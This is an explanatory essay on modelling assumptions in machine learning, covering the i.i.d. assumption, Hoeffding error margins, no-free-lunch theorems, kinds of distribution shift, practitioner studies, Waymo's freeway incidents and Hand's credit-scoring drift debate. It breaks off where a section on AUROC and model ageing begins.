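# Modelling assumptions in machine learning and how they fail when data change

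## What a modelling assumption is and what "same distribution" buys

Machine learning means fitting a prediction rule to examples instead of writing the rule by hand. For example, a lender collects past loan applications and records of who repaid, and an algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces those outcomes. The fitted rule is called a model. The examples used to fit it are its training data, and the new cases it is applied to, whose outcomes nobody knows yet, are its deployment data.

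Records of old loans do not logically imply anything about the next applicant. Anyone who concludes from them that a model will work on new applicants is therefore relying on a further premise, called a modelling assumption, whether or not they wrote it down. In *Causal Inference Isn't Special*, Fernández-Loría (2025) gives the most general version, that the relationships found in cases with known outcomes also hold in cases without them. This is rarely guaranteed, and Fernández-Loría warns that a model with perfect accuracy on its training data may fail completely where conditions differ in subtle but important ways.

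Suppose a model misjudged 5% of the patients in a test, and we conclude that it will misjudge about 5% of the patients at a clinic. This conclusion assumes that the clinic's patients resemble the test patients in every respect that matters. Anyone can check the test result by counting, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumed resemblance. That assumption is about the clinic, so studying the model cannot show whether it is true.

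### One unchanging distribution

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the standard setting with a fruit stall. A shopper at the Groningen market has bought and tasted some mangoes, and wants to predict whether another one is good from its colour and softness. The distribution is how often each combination of colour, softness and taste occurs. The i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption is that all mangoes, past and future, come independently from one unchanging distribution.

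The premise that all the mangoes come from the same distribution gives "true error" a meaning: the probability that the model misjudges a mango picked at random from that distribution. If the distribution drifted from week to week, there would be no single true error. Nobody knows the distribution, so nobody can calculate the true error, and it has to be estimated from a sample. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the i.i.d. assumption a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption, but only in a footnote, because their own dispute is about something else.

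Jacob Bernoulli relied on the i.i.d. assumption for the first law of large numbers, the theorem that averages stabilise as observations accumulate. Leibniz objected in letters to him that the world is always changing, and that probabilities change as causes do. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, recounts the exchange and agrees that the assumption is very limited, but is unsure whether it is still the right place to start. A closely related assumption is exchangeability, which means that the order of the examples carries no information. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, exchangeability is essentially equivalent to the i.i.d. assumption for infinite sequences.

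### What the assumption buys

A model's error on its own training data is a poor guide to its true error. Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) shows this with a simple algorithm that predicts for each new case the outcome of the most similar training case. The algorithm makes no mistakes on the training data, because each training case is most similar to itself, but it will usually make mistakes on fresh data.

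The remedy is to hold out some examples, fit the model to the rest, and count its errors on the held-out ones. Seldin explains why this works by imagining that one example is replaced with a new one from the same distribution. Replacing a training example might change the model, but replacing a held-out example does not. Held-out and future cases are therefore interchangeable for the finished model, so its held-out error equals, on average, its error on future cases.

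How far off it may be in a single test follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a result about averages of independent quantities that lie between fixed limits. For *n* held-out cases, and an accepted chance δ of being wrong, the measured error lies within

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2*n* )

of the true error. With δ at 5%, the formula yields these margins:

| Held-out cases | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
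| 100 | ±13.6 percentage points |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 percentage points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 percentage points |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.14 percentage points |

If a model gets 8% of 1,000 held-out cases wrong, a tester can infer that its true error is between about 3.7% and 12.3%. Inferences made this way are right at least 95% of the time.

All of this follows from one premise. The formula has no term for the type of model, the number of inputs or the shape of the distribution, so a two-input rule for mangoes and a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers get the same margin from the same number of held-out cases. The tester also does not need to know how mangoes ripen.

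Independence is essential to the proof. Seldin notes that one can construct dependent data whose average never approaches the true value, however much is collected. A thousand photographs of one mango are, for this purpose, close to a single observation. The tester must also have fixed the model before looking at the held-out cases. If a team tries 100 models on the same 1,000 cases and keeps the best, the chance that at least one scored well by luck is higher than with a single model, and the margin that covers all 100 at once widens from 4.3 points to about 6.4.

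### The part that held-out cases cannot measure

The margins above concern error on the distribution that supplied the training data. What a user cares about is error in deployment, and one can always write that as a sum:

deployment error = error on the training distribution + gap caused by shift

The gap is defined as the difference between the other two quantities, so the equation is always true. Distribution shift is any difference between the training and deployment distributions. The i.i.d. assumption rules out shift, so under it the gap is zero and a held-out test measures everything of interest. When the distributions differ, the gap may be small or large, and it may be negative if the deployment cases are easier.

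A larger held-out test set reduces the uncertainty about error on the training distribution, but it does not change the gap between that error and the error on new data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives a short proof that can be adapted to the fruit stall. Suppose no mango in the original data was both dark green and soft, and a new supplier's variety, which is both, now makes up 30% of the stock. These soft green mangoes could all be good or all be bad, and the original data would be the same in either case. Any algorithm trained only on those data must therefore produce the same model in both cases. The soft green mangoes that the model classifies correctly in one case are the ones it misclassifies in the other, so in at least one case it misclassifies half or more of them.

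Suppose the model's true error is 5% on the familiar fruit, which still makes up 70% of the stock in its old proportions. In the worse world, the model is wrong on at least half of the other 30%, so its deployment error is at least 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50%, or 18.5%. This would be true even if the shopper had held out a million mangoes and estimated the 5% to within 0.14 percentage points.

A model can fail even without new kinds of input. If mangoes looked the same as before but the link between their appearance and taste reversed completely, a model that had been wrong about 5% of them would be wrong about 95%.

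Bounding the gap between training and deployment error requires knowing or assuming something about deployment. Zhao sets out a well-known bound by Shai Ben-David and collaborators for problems with two possible outcomes. It caps deployment error at the sum of three quantities: the error on the training distribution, a measure of how much the candidate rules' disagreement with one another differs between the two sets of inputs, and the combined error of the best single rule for both settings. Estimating the second quantity takes inputs from deployment, but not their outcomes. The third depends on deployment outcomes, so a researcher who has none must assume that some single rule works well in both settings. The bound is useful mainly because it shows where this assumption is needed.

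### Why some assumption is unavoidable

One might still hope for an algorithm good enough to need no premise, one that simply let the data decide. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s, rule this out. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate them with breakfast. A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, reeking or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Someone has tried six of the kinds and disliked them all. Two kinds remain untried, and there are four ways they could turn out. Take an algorithm that predicts "bad" for one of them and "tasty" for the other:

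| Untried bowl A | Untried bowl B | Errors of the prediction "A bad, B tasty" |
|---|---|---|
| bad | bad | 1 of 2 |
| bad | tasty | 0 of 2 |
| tasty | bad | 2 of 2 |
| tasty | tasty | 1 of 2 |

Any other prediction gets the same four scores in a different order. Averaged over the four possibilities, every algorithm is wrong half the time, including one that sees six bad bowls and predicts that the next will be tasty.

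The problem in this small example gets worse with a larger table. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) considers a function that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. It sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Asked what it does to 0, most people answer 0, assuming that the function leaves every number unchanged. But about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and equal numbers of them give each of the nineteen possible answers. One of them is a cubic formula that gives 9.

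The usual advice to prefer a small family of candidate rules does not settle the matter either. A rule from a small family that fits the data is less likely to have done so by luck, but Ebtekar and colleagues put the do-nothing function in a family of 361 straight-line formulas and the rival in a family of 361 cubics. Someone who favours the straight lines has brought a preference to the data, and researchers call such a preference an inductive bias.

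Past success with straight lines cannot by itself produce the preference for them. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count applies to whole problems. If each problem solved in the past is treated as a single observation, the record of solved problems is compatible with every possible next problem, in equal numbers. In their toy version of evolution, each creature in an unlimited population computes one of the possible functions, assigned at random, and survives a day only if it answers that day's question correctly. After three days, all survivors answer correctly for 4, 8 and 11. On day four, faced with a new number, they survive at the rate expected by chance. Selection on experience improves later predictions only if some functions were already more common than others in the starting population.

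### From scepticism to local premises

Wolpert originally interpreted the No Free Lunch theorems to mean that all learning algorithms are equivalent. This applies even to methods for choosing among algorithms. Cross-validation, the routine method, picks the algorithm that best predicts examples held back from its training, while anti-cross-validation would pick the one that predicts them worst. Wolpert (2020) writes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that, over the set of all possible problems, anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation as often as the reverse. Wolpert does not recommend anti-cross-validation, and denies that the theorems are an argument for treating all problems as equally likely; the equal weighting is a mathematical tool. Preferring cross-validation therefore requires an assumption about which problems arise in the world, and in Wolpert's view nobody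 has ever written that assumption down formally.

This result is consistent with Hoeffding's inequality, which makes held-out tests look so trustworthy. The inequality concerns how accurately one can measure a finished model's error, and it doesn't guarantee that any algorithm will find a good model. If outcomes were pure coin flips, held-out tests would be just as precise, and nearly every model would have close to 50% error. A low held-out error is therefore decent evidence that the algorithm's bias suited the training distribution, but it doesn't show whether that bias suits another distribution.

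Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept Wolpert's mathematics but reject the sceptical reading of it. They object to averaging over every possible labelling with equal weight. This assumes that, however many examples one has seen, the next label is still fifty-fifty, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Wolpert has not justified that weighting, and they see no reason why others should have to refute it. Without it, one can still make the weaker claim that, for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well.

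Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose that many standard algorithms take a second input besides data, a set of candidate rules that the user supplies for each application. They call this set a model, but "model class" is more common and avoids confusion with the single fitted rule. The bias enters explicitly through the model class, and one can then ask whether the algorithm makes good use of its inputs.

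The i.i.d. assumption often gives a provable reason to prefer one learning algorithm over another. Suppose an algorithm picks the rule in a class that made the fewest errors on the training data. Under the i.i.d. assumption, its true error exceeds that of the best rule in the class, on average, by at most √(ln *N* / (2*n*)), where *N* is the number of rules and *n* the number of training examples. With 1,000 rules and 1,000 examples, that is 5.9 percentage points, and with a million rules it is only 8.3. The opposite algorithm, which picks the rule with the most training errors, has a true error within the same margin of the worst rule's, on average, so it would be odd to call the two algorithms equally justified. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue in the same way for preferring cross-validation to its opposite, which picks the candidate with the highest validation error.

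The reply seems right within its limits, which its proponents acknowledge. The guarantee depends on the i.i.d. assumption and extends little beyond it. It also only compares the fitted rule with the best rule in the class, which may itself be useless. The choice of class needs its own justification, which will rest on earlier inferences with their own assumptions. This leads back to the general philosophical problem of why the past is any guide to the future.

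Deep learning blurs the line between algorithm and model class. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that modern networks draw on classes so large that the classical guarantees become empty, yet the networks predict well even after fitting their training data perfectly. Many researchers attribute this to a built-in preference for simple rules. No theorem connects simplicity in this sense to good prediction, so in Sterkenburg and colleagues' view, this explanation relies on a substantive assumption that nobody has argued for.

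Ebtekar and colleagues defend a more ambitious answer, which is to favour whatever rules a short computer program can express when it may use all the information already available. They prove that another predictor can outperform this ideal method only to the extent that its code contains extra information about the data. However, no computer can run the method, and the guarantee is again relative. It limits how much worse the method can do than other predictors, but does not promise a low error on next month's patients.

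Sterkenburg and Grünwald take the most practically useful idea in this debate from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that every inference from experience needs some assumption, but not necessarily the same one. Sober was correcting Hume, who thought that a single assumption, the uniformity of nature, lay behind all such inferences. The shopper at the stall must assume that colour and softness go with taste in the mangoes on sale there, while a bank must assume something quite different about borrowers.

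Whether a modelling assumption is true therefore depends on where the model is used. The same assumption can hold for a fitted model in one town and fail for that model in the next. Checking it requires knowledge of both towns, such as who the patients are or where the fruit comes from, which neither a proof about the algorithm nor a test score from the first town can provide.

### Three ways a distribution can change

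Zhao makes the corresponding point about distribution shift. If deployment data can differ from training data in any way, no algorithm is safe from failure, so it is useful to specify which part of the distribution stays the same. Researchers have names for three common cases.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the chance of each outcome given the input stays the same. Late in the season the stall sells far more soft mangoes than it did in spring, but a mango of any given colour and softness is as likely to be good as before.

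In label shift, the proportions of the outcomes change, but the inputs typical of each outcome do not. During a flu epidemic, a much larger share of the people in a doctor's waiting room have flu. Those with flu still cough and run a fever as flu patients did in the summer, and the symptoms of those without flu have not changed either.

In conditional shift, often called concept drift, the chance of an outcome changes for the same input. For example, the stall switches to a variety that stays green when ripe. A soft green mango was probably bad last month but is probably good today, so a shopper who follows the old rule will reject good fruit.

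## How assumptions are written down or left out

Mathematicians have to state their assumptions. Hoeffding's inequality would be false without its conditions, such as independence. *REAL ML* (Smith, Amershi and colleagues, 2022) quotes a learning theorist who defines a limitation in the same way, saying that the result stops working without its assumptions.

People who build models don't have to list every assumption they make. Researchers may mention some in a paper's limitations section, and a company may mention some in the documentation it publishes with a model. Often, though, an assumption isn't written down, and readers can only infer it from what the builders did.

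Suppose an analyst shuffles five years of hospital records and sets aside a fifth for testing. The training and test sets both contain records from every year, so they resemble each other no matter how much the patients changed over that time. The test estimates the model's error on a patient picked at random from those five years. To apply the estimate to next year's patients, the analyst must assume that they will resemble the five-year mixture, but doesn't have to write this assumption down. Training on the first four years and testing on the fifth would require a different assumption, roughly that the coming year will bring no more change than the last one did.

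Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, observe that developers often assume the data in training, testing and use are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Their review is for safety engineers, who must examine this assumption.

### What practitioners do with assumptions

In *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) studied how people who work on machine learning think about assumptions. They took their definition from informal logic, the branch of philosophy that deals with everyday arguments. An assumption is a premise in an argument, and it always supports a conclusion, which they call the target. For example, someone who drops a column from a data set to get a simpler model may be assuming that the column is unnecessary. Actions can imply arguments that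 nobody has put into words. A developer may leave certain texts out of the training data without saying why, and a safety expert may later have to work out the reasoning.

The researchers advertised in online AI communities, received 52 replies and chose 22 people with relevant experience. Thirteen were engineers or scientists working with data and machine learning, five were managers, and the other four included designers, ethicists and academics. In interviews of about an hour, the researchers asked what people took for granted in their work, how they noticed an assumption and what they did next.

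People cannot report assumptions they are unaware of making, so in the second part of the interviews, all participants read the same short passages and thought aloud about them. The passages were adapted from the documentation of three large language models (Google's PaLM 2, Meta's Llama 2 and the openly developed BLOOM). In the Llama 2 passage, Meta explains that it did no additional filtering of its data sets, so that the model would be useful for more tasks, such as classifying hate speech. The BLOOM passage describes a test for bias that uses pairs of sentences such as "Women can't drive" and "Men can't drive", and measures whether the model systematically prefers the stereotype. A PaLM 2 passage gives counts of words that refer to people's identities. Participants noticed that Google had apparently used these counts to measure how well the data represent different groups, but had not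 explicitly stated the assumption that the counts measure this.

Many participants spent more time understanding and justifying the computational steps in these passages than questioning the premises behind them. Those with technical jobs often stopped asking questions once they reached a figure such as "40% higher". To show what this can miss, an AI ethicist in the group gave the example of a model that does well on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, but may still be unable to solve legal problems.

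Mothilal and colleagues found that practitioners understood assumptions in two ways. Some saw them as givens, which lie outside the work and have to be in place before it starts. One developer's most basic assumption was that numbers can model human behaviour, since otherwise "there's no work". People seldom examine such a given, because the whole project depends on it, and they seldom say which conclusion it supports. Some givens become requirements once someone with authority approves them, and others end up in a list of limitations.

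Other practitioners tied each assumption to a step of the work, such as cleaning the data, choosing a model or meeting a business goal. One scientist said the team had no time to check everything and treated an empty field in the data as simply empty. Such an assumption is easier to examine because its purpose is clear. In hospital records, for example, a missing blood test may mean that a doctor saw no need for one, which is informative about the patient. But a team has to clean the data somehow, so it also has an incentive to justify whatever assumption lets it continue working.

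Engineers can think of the i.i.d. assumption as a condition that makes machine learning possible or as part of the step of splitting the data. The choice matters in practice, because an engineer who connects the assumption with splitting the data can ask whether to split by date instead of at random, while one who sees it as a general condition has no obvious reason to question it.

### Checks that wait for a surprise

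Most of the practitioners looked for assumptions only after something unexpected happened, an attitude one participant called "innocent until proven guilty". A technical lead described taking some things for granted, building a model, and looking for data leakage only if the results were suspiciously good. Leakage means the model had information in testing that it would not have in use. Another participant became wary when data fell too neatly into categories. A lead data scientist said questions often arise only when a result has unexpected consequences for the business.

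This habit can catch an assumption whose failure distorts the results during development. It helps much less with distribution shift, because the surprising results then appear only after people have started using the model.

Written records did not help much either. Practitioners mostly recorded assumptions without the conclusions they were meant to support. Some teams used trackers that listed a simple description of each assumption and the person responsible for it, but seldom the reason the team needed it. One technical lead would rewrite an assumption several times to make it short and clear, then forget what had prompted it. Readers may also ignore the records. One data scientist who uses language models goes straight to the technical documents and benchmarks, and treats the safety reports as "terms and conditions".

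An assumption stated without its purpose is hard to judge, because the evidence it needs depends on that purpose. Records from one city may be enough to show that a program runs, but nearly useless for estimating its error in another city.

Mothilal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a one-word answer. In a questionnaire about the people who label data, Google had to say whether it had given priority to any subgroups or perspectives in choosing labellers for PaLM 2. It answered "No." Mothilal and colleagues take the target to be inclusive hiring, and suggest three premises that could connect the answer to it:

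- The world already has equal representation, so there is no need to give any group priority.
- Doing nothing is better than raising or lowering the share of some group.
- Hiring stays inclusive as long as nobody gets priority.

Counting the labellers in each group would be a good test of the last premise, but it would not settle whether doing nothing was the best option. A critic cannot tell from the answer "No" which premise Google relied on, if any.

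Twenty-two interviews can show that a way of thinking exists and how it affects someone's work. They are also likely to reveal any reasonably common attitude. If one in ten practitioners held a view, a random sample of 22 would include at least one person who held it about 90% of the time. But the interviews cannot show how common a view is. Even for a random sample of 22, Hoeffding's formula gives a margin of error of about 29 percentage points either way.

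The researchers selected the participants from volunteers, so the sample was not random, and 18 of the 22 were in the Global North. Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may not be statistically representative. They add that the study presupposed that assumptions matter, which may have led participants to sound more concerned about them than they usually are.

### Tools for drawing assumptions out

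Smith and colleagues designed REAL ML, a set of guided exercises, to help researchers find and describe the limitations of their own papers. During development, 20 machine learning researchers tried successive versions on papers they had already written, six experts with backgrounds in fields such as psychology and research ethics reviewed it, and four more researchers used a nearly final version on unpublished work.

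A user starts with a list of decisions that commonly cause limitations. One is how to state the problem mathematically, with the assumption of i.i.d. data points as an example. The user then works through a list of types of limitation, each with questions. Under robustness, the user considers how sensitive the results are to minor violations of assumptions. Smith and colleagues put the decisions before the types because people who saw the types first tended to stick to the examples. The last steps are to think through alternative approaches and what different readers need to know, and to draft a limitations section. The exercise takes at least an hour and three quarters.

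All four researchers who tested the late version of the tool agreed that it had better prepared them to write about limitations. This is weak evidence, because the testers came from Smith and colleagues' own institutions or were close collaborators, and they were reporting their own impressions. Smith and colleagues say they have not fully evaluated the final tool.

The interviews also showed that researchers sometimes leave out limitations they know about, a problem that no worksheet can solve. More than half of the participants mentioned the fear that disclosing limitations would get a paper rejected. One said that reviewers may reject a paper for mentioning too few limitations or too many. Another left out limitations that could harm society because other papers in the field did not mention them. A third said that researchers want to overstate how widely their results apply because reviewers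 value general results.

Conferences can change these incentives more directly than a voluntary tool can. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced a checklist for authors in 2021. In the checklist's guidelines, the conference asks authors to point out strong assumptions and discuss how robust the results are when those assumptions fail. It also encourages a separate limitations section. In 2022, Smith and colleagues still described discussion of limitations as uncommon, but the checklist had had little time to take effect.

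Other tools document the products of research. A model card is a short description of a model, including its intended uses and test results. A datasheet describes a data set, including who collected it, how and why. With both, developers are meant to uncover their assumptions by answering questions about each stage of the work, and are not asked for them directly.

Evidence on whether this happens is limited. Mothilal and colleagues complain that assessments of such documents mostly measure whether developers have filled in each section, and cite an analysis of 32,111 model cards as an example. Google's "No" would count as a completed answer. They also cite a more encouraging 2021 study by Karen Boyd, which found that datasheets help engineers notice ethical issues in training data, though that is different from working out what a conclusion depends on.

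Forms can make matters worse. A designer who worked with state organisations told Mothilal and colleagues about a risk questionnaire that required a team to write a plan for controlling any risks it found. Critics objected that a team could propose a horrific system and still pass if it wrote the plan. Mothilal and colleagues therefore recommend using existing tools more thoughtfully rather than producing many new ones.

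### Unstated assumptions in benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of test cases on which researchers compare models. Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, points out that benchmarks also serve as a rough model of the real world. Using them this way requires an assumption about context that users may never have stated. Groh argues that such assumptions lead to errors in recognising facial expressions, detecting faked videos and diagnosing illness.

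One researcher whom Smith and colleagues interviewed had tested a model on a data set that contained only Western music. The researcher knew that this limited the claims the paper could make, and could have written two more pages about it, but thought they would probably waste the audience's time. The omission does little harm if the paper only ranks two methods on Western music, but if it reports how accurately a model handles music in general, readers need to know that the test data were all Western.

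Groh proposes that experts look for meaningful features of the data on which a model systematically fails, that researchers use dynamic benchmarks designed around how the data arise, and that developers make a model's limitations clear. Makers of driverless cars already have a formal way to state such limitations.

### The operational design domain

An operational design domain is a written statement of the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself, such as roads, speeds and weather. Hodge and colleagues explain that many of the assumptions behind a safety argument rest on this domain. Engineers collect evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe within the domain, and they cannot assume any guarantee holds outside it.

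Regulators can write such conditions into permits. An early permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) allowed Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, to offer a commercial service in parts of two counties, on roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour, including in rain and light fog. The DMV has since enlarged the area, as CBS News reported in *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

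A vehicle can stay inside its written domain and still meet something that it handles badly. Hodge and colleagues give the example of traffic signs and a car built for Europe. The operator can tell from the written domain that Chinese signs are not covered, but not that the car may miss a rare European sign. The model may not have learned that sign from a handful of training images, or developers may have chosen settings that give the best overall score but cause the model to miss it.

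A broad description such as "freeway driving" can include conditions that a system handles poorly, as Waymo's cars did with construction zones in 2026. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo describes six events in April in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software to recognise construction zones better and give them higher priority, and began returning to freeways on June 25.

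On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. It noted that the construction zone incident had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*). Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets. The company said the incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

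The public statements do not establish that distribution shift caused the incidents, although construction zones are unusual and no two are alike. For the spring incidents, Waymo wrote that the software had wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It gave no comparable explanation for the November incidents, telling Kelety only that it had restricted freeway driving elsewhere "to evaluate our performance".

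Days after the ban, Waymo issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* (The Machine Record) quotes Waymo attributing the lane problem to "unusual circumstances", a phrase that does not identify a cause.

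Even without knowing the cause of the incidents, we can identify an assumption behind the permission to drive on freeways. That permission covers both open lanes and lanes full of workers and machinery, so anyone who relied on it was assuming that the cars would recognise a closed lane and stay out. The incidents showed that they did not always do so. The DMV's conditions for lifting the ban are more specific, requiring Waymo to supply evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

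Narrowing the domain is also a quick remedy because it works before anyone has found the cause. The DMV did this by adding a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit, as Potter describes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo had done something similar in April, after finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, the company tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy.

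### Rewriting "the data are representative"

Data can be described just as precisely. Suppose three hospitals have a model that predicts which adult patients will have to return within 30 days of going home. The model misjudged 8% of the 10,000 patients in a held-out test. Its documentation contains the sentence "The data are representative."

This could mean that the patients resemble the population of the city, all hospital patients in the country, or the people on whom the hospitals will use the model. The sentence also contains no dates and no conclusion. A more useful version has four parts:

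| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults whom these three hospitals send home |
| Period | Patients from 2024 and 2025, whose records supplied the test, resemble those of 2027 |
| Conclusion it supports | The model will misjudge about 8% of the 2027 patients |
| Observation that would refute it | The model misjudges more than 137 of 1,000 patients picked at random from 2027 |

The number 137 comes from the margins in Hoeffding's formula, which are 1.4 percentage points for the test on 10,000 patients and 4.3 for a new sample of 1,000. Adding both to the 8% error rate gives 13.7%, or 137 patients in 1,000. If the assumption is true, chance alone will produce a higher figure at most 5% of the time. A lower figure would not prove the assumption, because a sample of 1,000 can easily miss a small increase in error.

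Writing out the parts also raises questions that were not obvious from the original sentence. One is whether a patient who goes to a fourth hospital counts as having returned. If the records cover only three hospitals, the model may have learned to count such patients as successes.

The hospitals won't have all the outcomes until early 2028. They can compare the patients' ages and diagnoses much sooner, and a large difference would be a good reason to re-examine the 8%. But a close match would not rule out conditional shift, in which similar patients become more or less likely to return. A hospital in another city adopting the model would have to change the first row of the table, and would then have no test of its own to support the third.

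## Assuming the same population later or elsewhere

Nearly every model in use is used on cases that are newer than its training data, and many are also used on cases from another place. A lender who relies on last year's test result assumes that next year's applicants will be like last year's. A hospital that buys a model trained in other hospitals assumes that its patients are like theirs. Neither can check its assumption on the first day of use, because the outcomes that would reveal a difference do not exist yet.

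### Loans from a British bank

*Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) examines what happens to such a model over several years. The data covered 92,258 customers who took out 24-month unsecured personal loans from a major UK bank between January 1993 and November 1997. The data included 17 inputs for each customer, and 8.86% of the customers turned out to be bad risks.

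Hand first built a prediction rule on data from just before this period, then tracked the share of customers it misjudged. That share rose even though the rule stayed the same, so Hand concluded that the customers had changed, and called this population drift. People respond to prices, new products, competitors and the state of the economy, and a bank that advertises differently attracts different applicants.

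The second experiment compared a simple model, linear discriminant analysis, with a more complicated one, a decision tree. Linear discriminant analysis multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A decision tree sorts customers through a series of questions, and can pick up finer patterns, such as a warning sign that matters only for young borrowers.

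Hand numbered the customers in order, trained both models on the odd-numbered customers up to 4,999, and tested them on the even-numbered customers up to 60,000. The models had therefore not seen any of the test customers, including the earliest. Because a model could score 91% by calling everyone a good risk, Hand weighted the errors to give good and bad customers equal importance as groups. A mistake about a bad customer counted about ten times as much as a mistake about a good one.

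At first the tree's errors were less costly than the linear rule's. Its lead later began to shrink, and the change was clear by about the 40,000th customer.

The tree's useful life would have been shorter than this suggests, because the bank could not have built it at customer 5,000. A loan can go bad in its third month, but the bank cannot be sure it is good until 24 months have passed. If the bank trained only on loans whose outcome it already knew, its sample would contain far too many defaulters. To get an unbiased sample of the first 5,000 customers, it would have to wait two years after the last of them had borrowed. About 1,560 new customers joined each month on average, so roughly 37,500 more would have joined during the wait. The bank could first have used the tree at around customer 42,500, after the people for whom its advantage was greatest had already borrowed.

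The experiment involved only one bank, one tree and one linear rule. The tree's lead over the rule faded, but the tree did not clearly fall behind. The experiment also does not show whether the mix of customers had changed or whether similar customers had become more or less likely to default.

### The argument for simple models

Hand also claimed, more broadly, that in many real problems the training cases do not come from the same distribution as the future ones. Hand suspected that the usual assumption that they do was "perhaps more often incorrect than correct", but based this judgement on experience and did not count cases to support it.

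Hand gives two reasons in the paper for using simple models. First, they achieve most of the possible improvement. On ten randomly selected data sets, he compared linear discriminant analysis with the best published result and with a rule that always predicts the most common outcome. On every data set, the linear method achieved about 85% or more of the best result's improvement over that rule. Second, the remaining improvement comes from small details of the training distribution, which are less likely to last than its broad features. A bank that pursues the last few points of accuracy may be fitting details that will have disappeared by the time the model is in use.

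The journal published replies from other statisticians and practitioners. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, read the same table differently. On a data set called Segmentation, the linear method achieved 91% of the possible improvement by Hand's measure, but it was wrong 8.3% of the time, nearly six times as often as the best method, which was wrong 1.4% of the time. Friedman pointed out that a post office whose address reader makes twice as many mistakes pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail.

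Friedman agreed that researchers neglect drift, and that good representative data usually matter more than the choice of method. But he disputed that older methods cope with drift any better. Models are protected by not following their training data too closely, which modern methods control with a setting called regularization. An old method has a fixed amount of regularization built in, and there is no particular reason why that amount should be right.

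Friedman also pointed out that cross-validation, which modellers usually use to choose the amount of regularization, will favour a model that fits the old population too closely, because the held-back examples come from that population too. He advised anyone who expects drift to regularize more heavily than the level cross-validation selects. He also called it "at best premature" to conclude that there had been very little progress.

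Gayler, a credit scoring consultant, sided with Hand in *Comment* (2006). Lenders typically wait at least a year for enough loans to default, and they also need time to collect applications, prepare the data, and build and install the model. The oldest data are commonly three years old when the model goes into use, and lenders often keep using it for another three years, or occasionally for more than five. By the end, they may be judging applicants by patterns that are six or more years old.

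According to Gayler, much of practitioners' value comes from guessing what will change. They distrust patterns that an automatic search finds in combinations of inputs, unless someone can explain why those patterns should last. Gayler accepted that trees fit better than linear models but degrade faster, and suggested using both. A linear model would make most of the prediction, and a tree would then be fitted to its errors. If the tree's patterns disappeared, the lender would still have the linear model.

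Stine (2006), in *Comment*, was sympathetic but wanted more evidence, and had expected "a rich portfolio of examples" of complex models failing. Stine did contribute an example of drift, in which a company wanted to predict which job applicants would succeed. The modellers had to wait two years to see which employees did. By the time the company tried to use the model, the economy and the applicants had changed, and the results were disappointing. This example supports Hand's point about delay but not the preference for simple models, because Stine doubted that any model would have coped.

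Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, added evidence for simple rules and described an exception to Hand's argument. Some small improvements matter even when we don't know the proportions of the outcomes or how serious each type of error is, and a method for comparing models under these conditions can show this.

In *Rejoinder* (2006), Hand narrowed the claim considerably. Hand accepted that the new methods were real advances and that old methods do not necessarily regularize by the right amount. On the shortage of examples, Hand argued that none would settle the matter, because if a simple model beat a complex one on drifting data, a critic could build a still more elaborate model that allowed for the drift and beat both. Hand therefore recommended simple models for people who don't know what will change, and modelling the change or regularizing more heavily for those who do. Hand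 also acknowledged that drift may be more apparent in credit scoring and fraud detection than in science and engineering.

This narrower position is easier to defend, but it still depends on the empirical claim that the extra accuracy of complex models tends to shrink over time. Testing that claim requires many models and data sets that cover several years.

### How models age

Many of these comparisons use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, abbreviated AUROC or AUC. If a model scores hospital patients by their risk of dying, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived, with a tie counting as half. A model that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every such pair correctly has an AUROC of 1.

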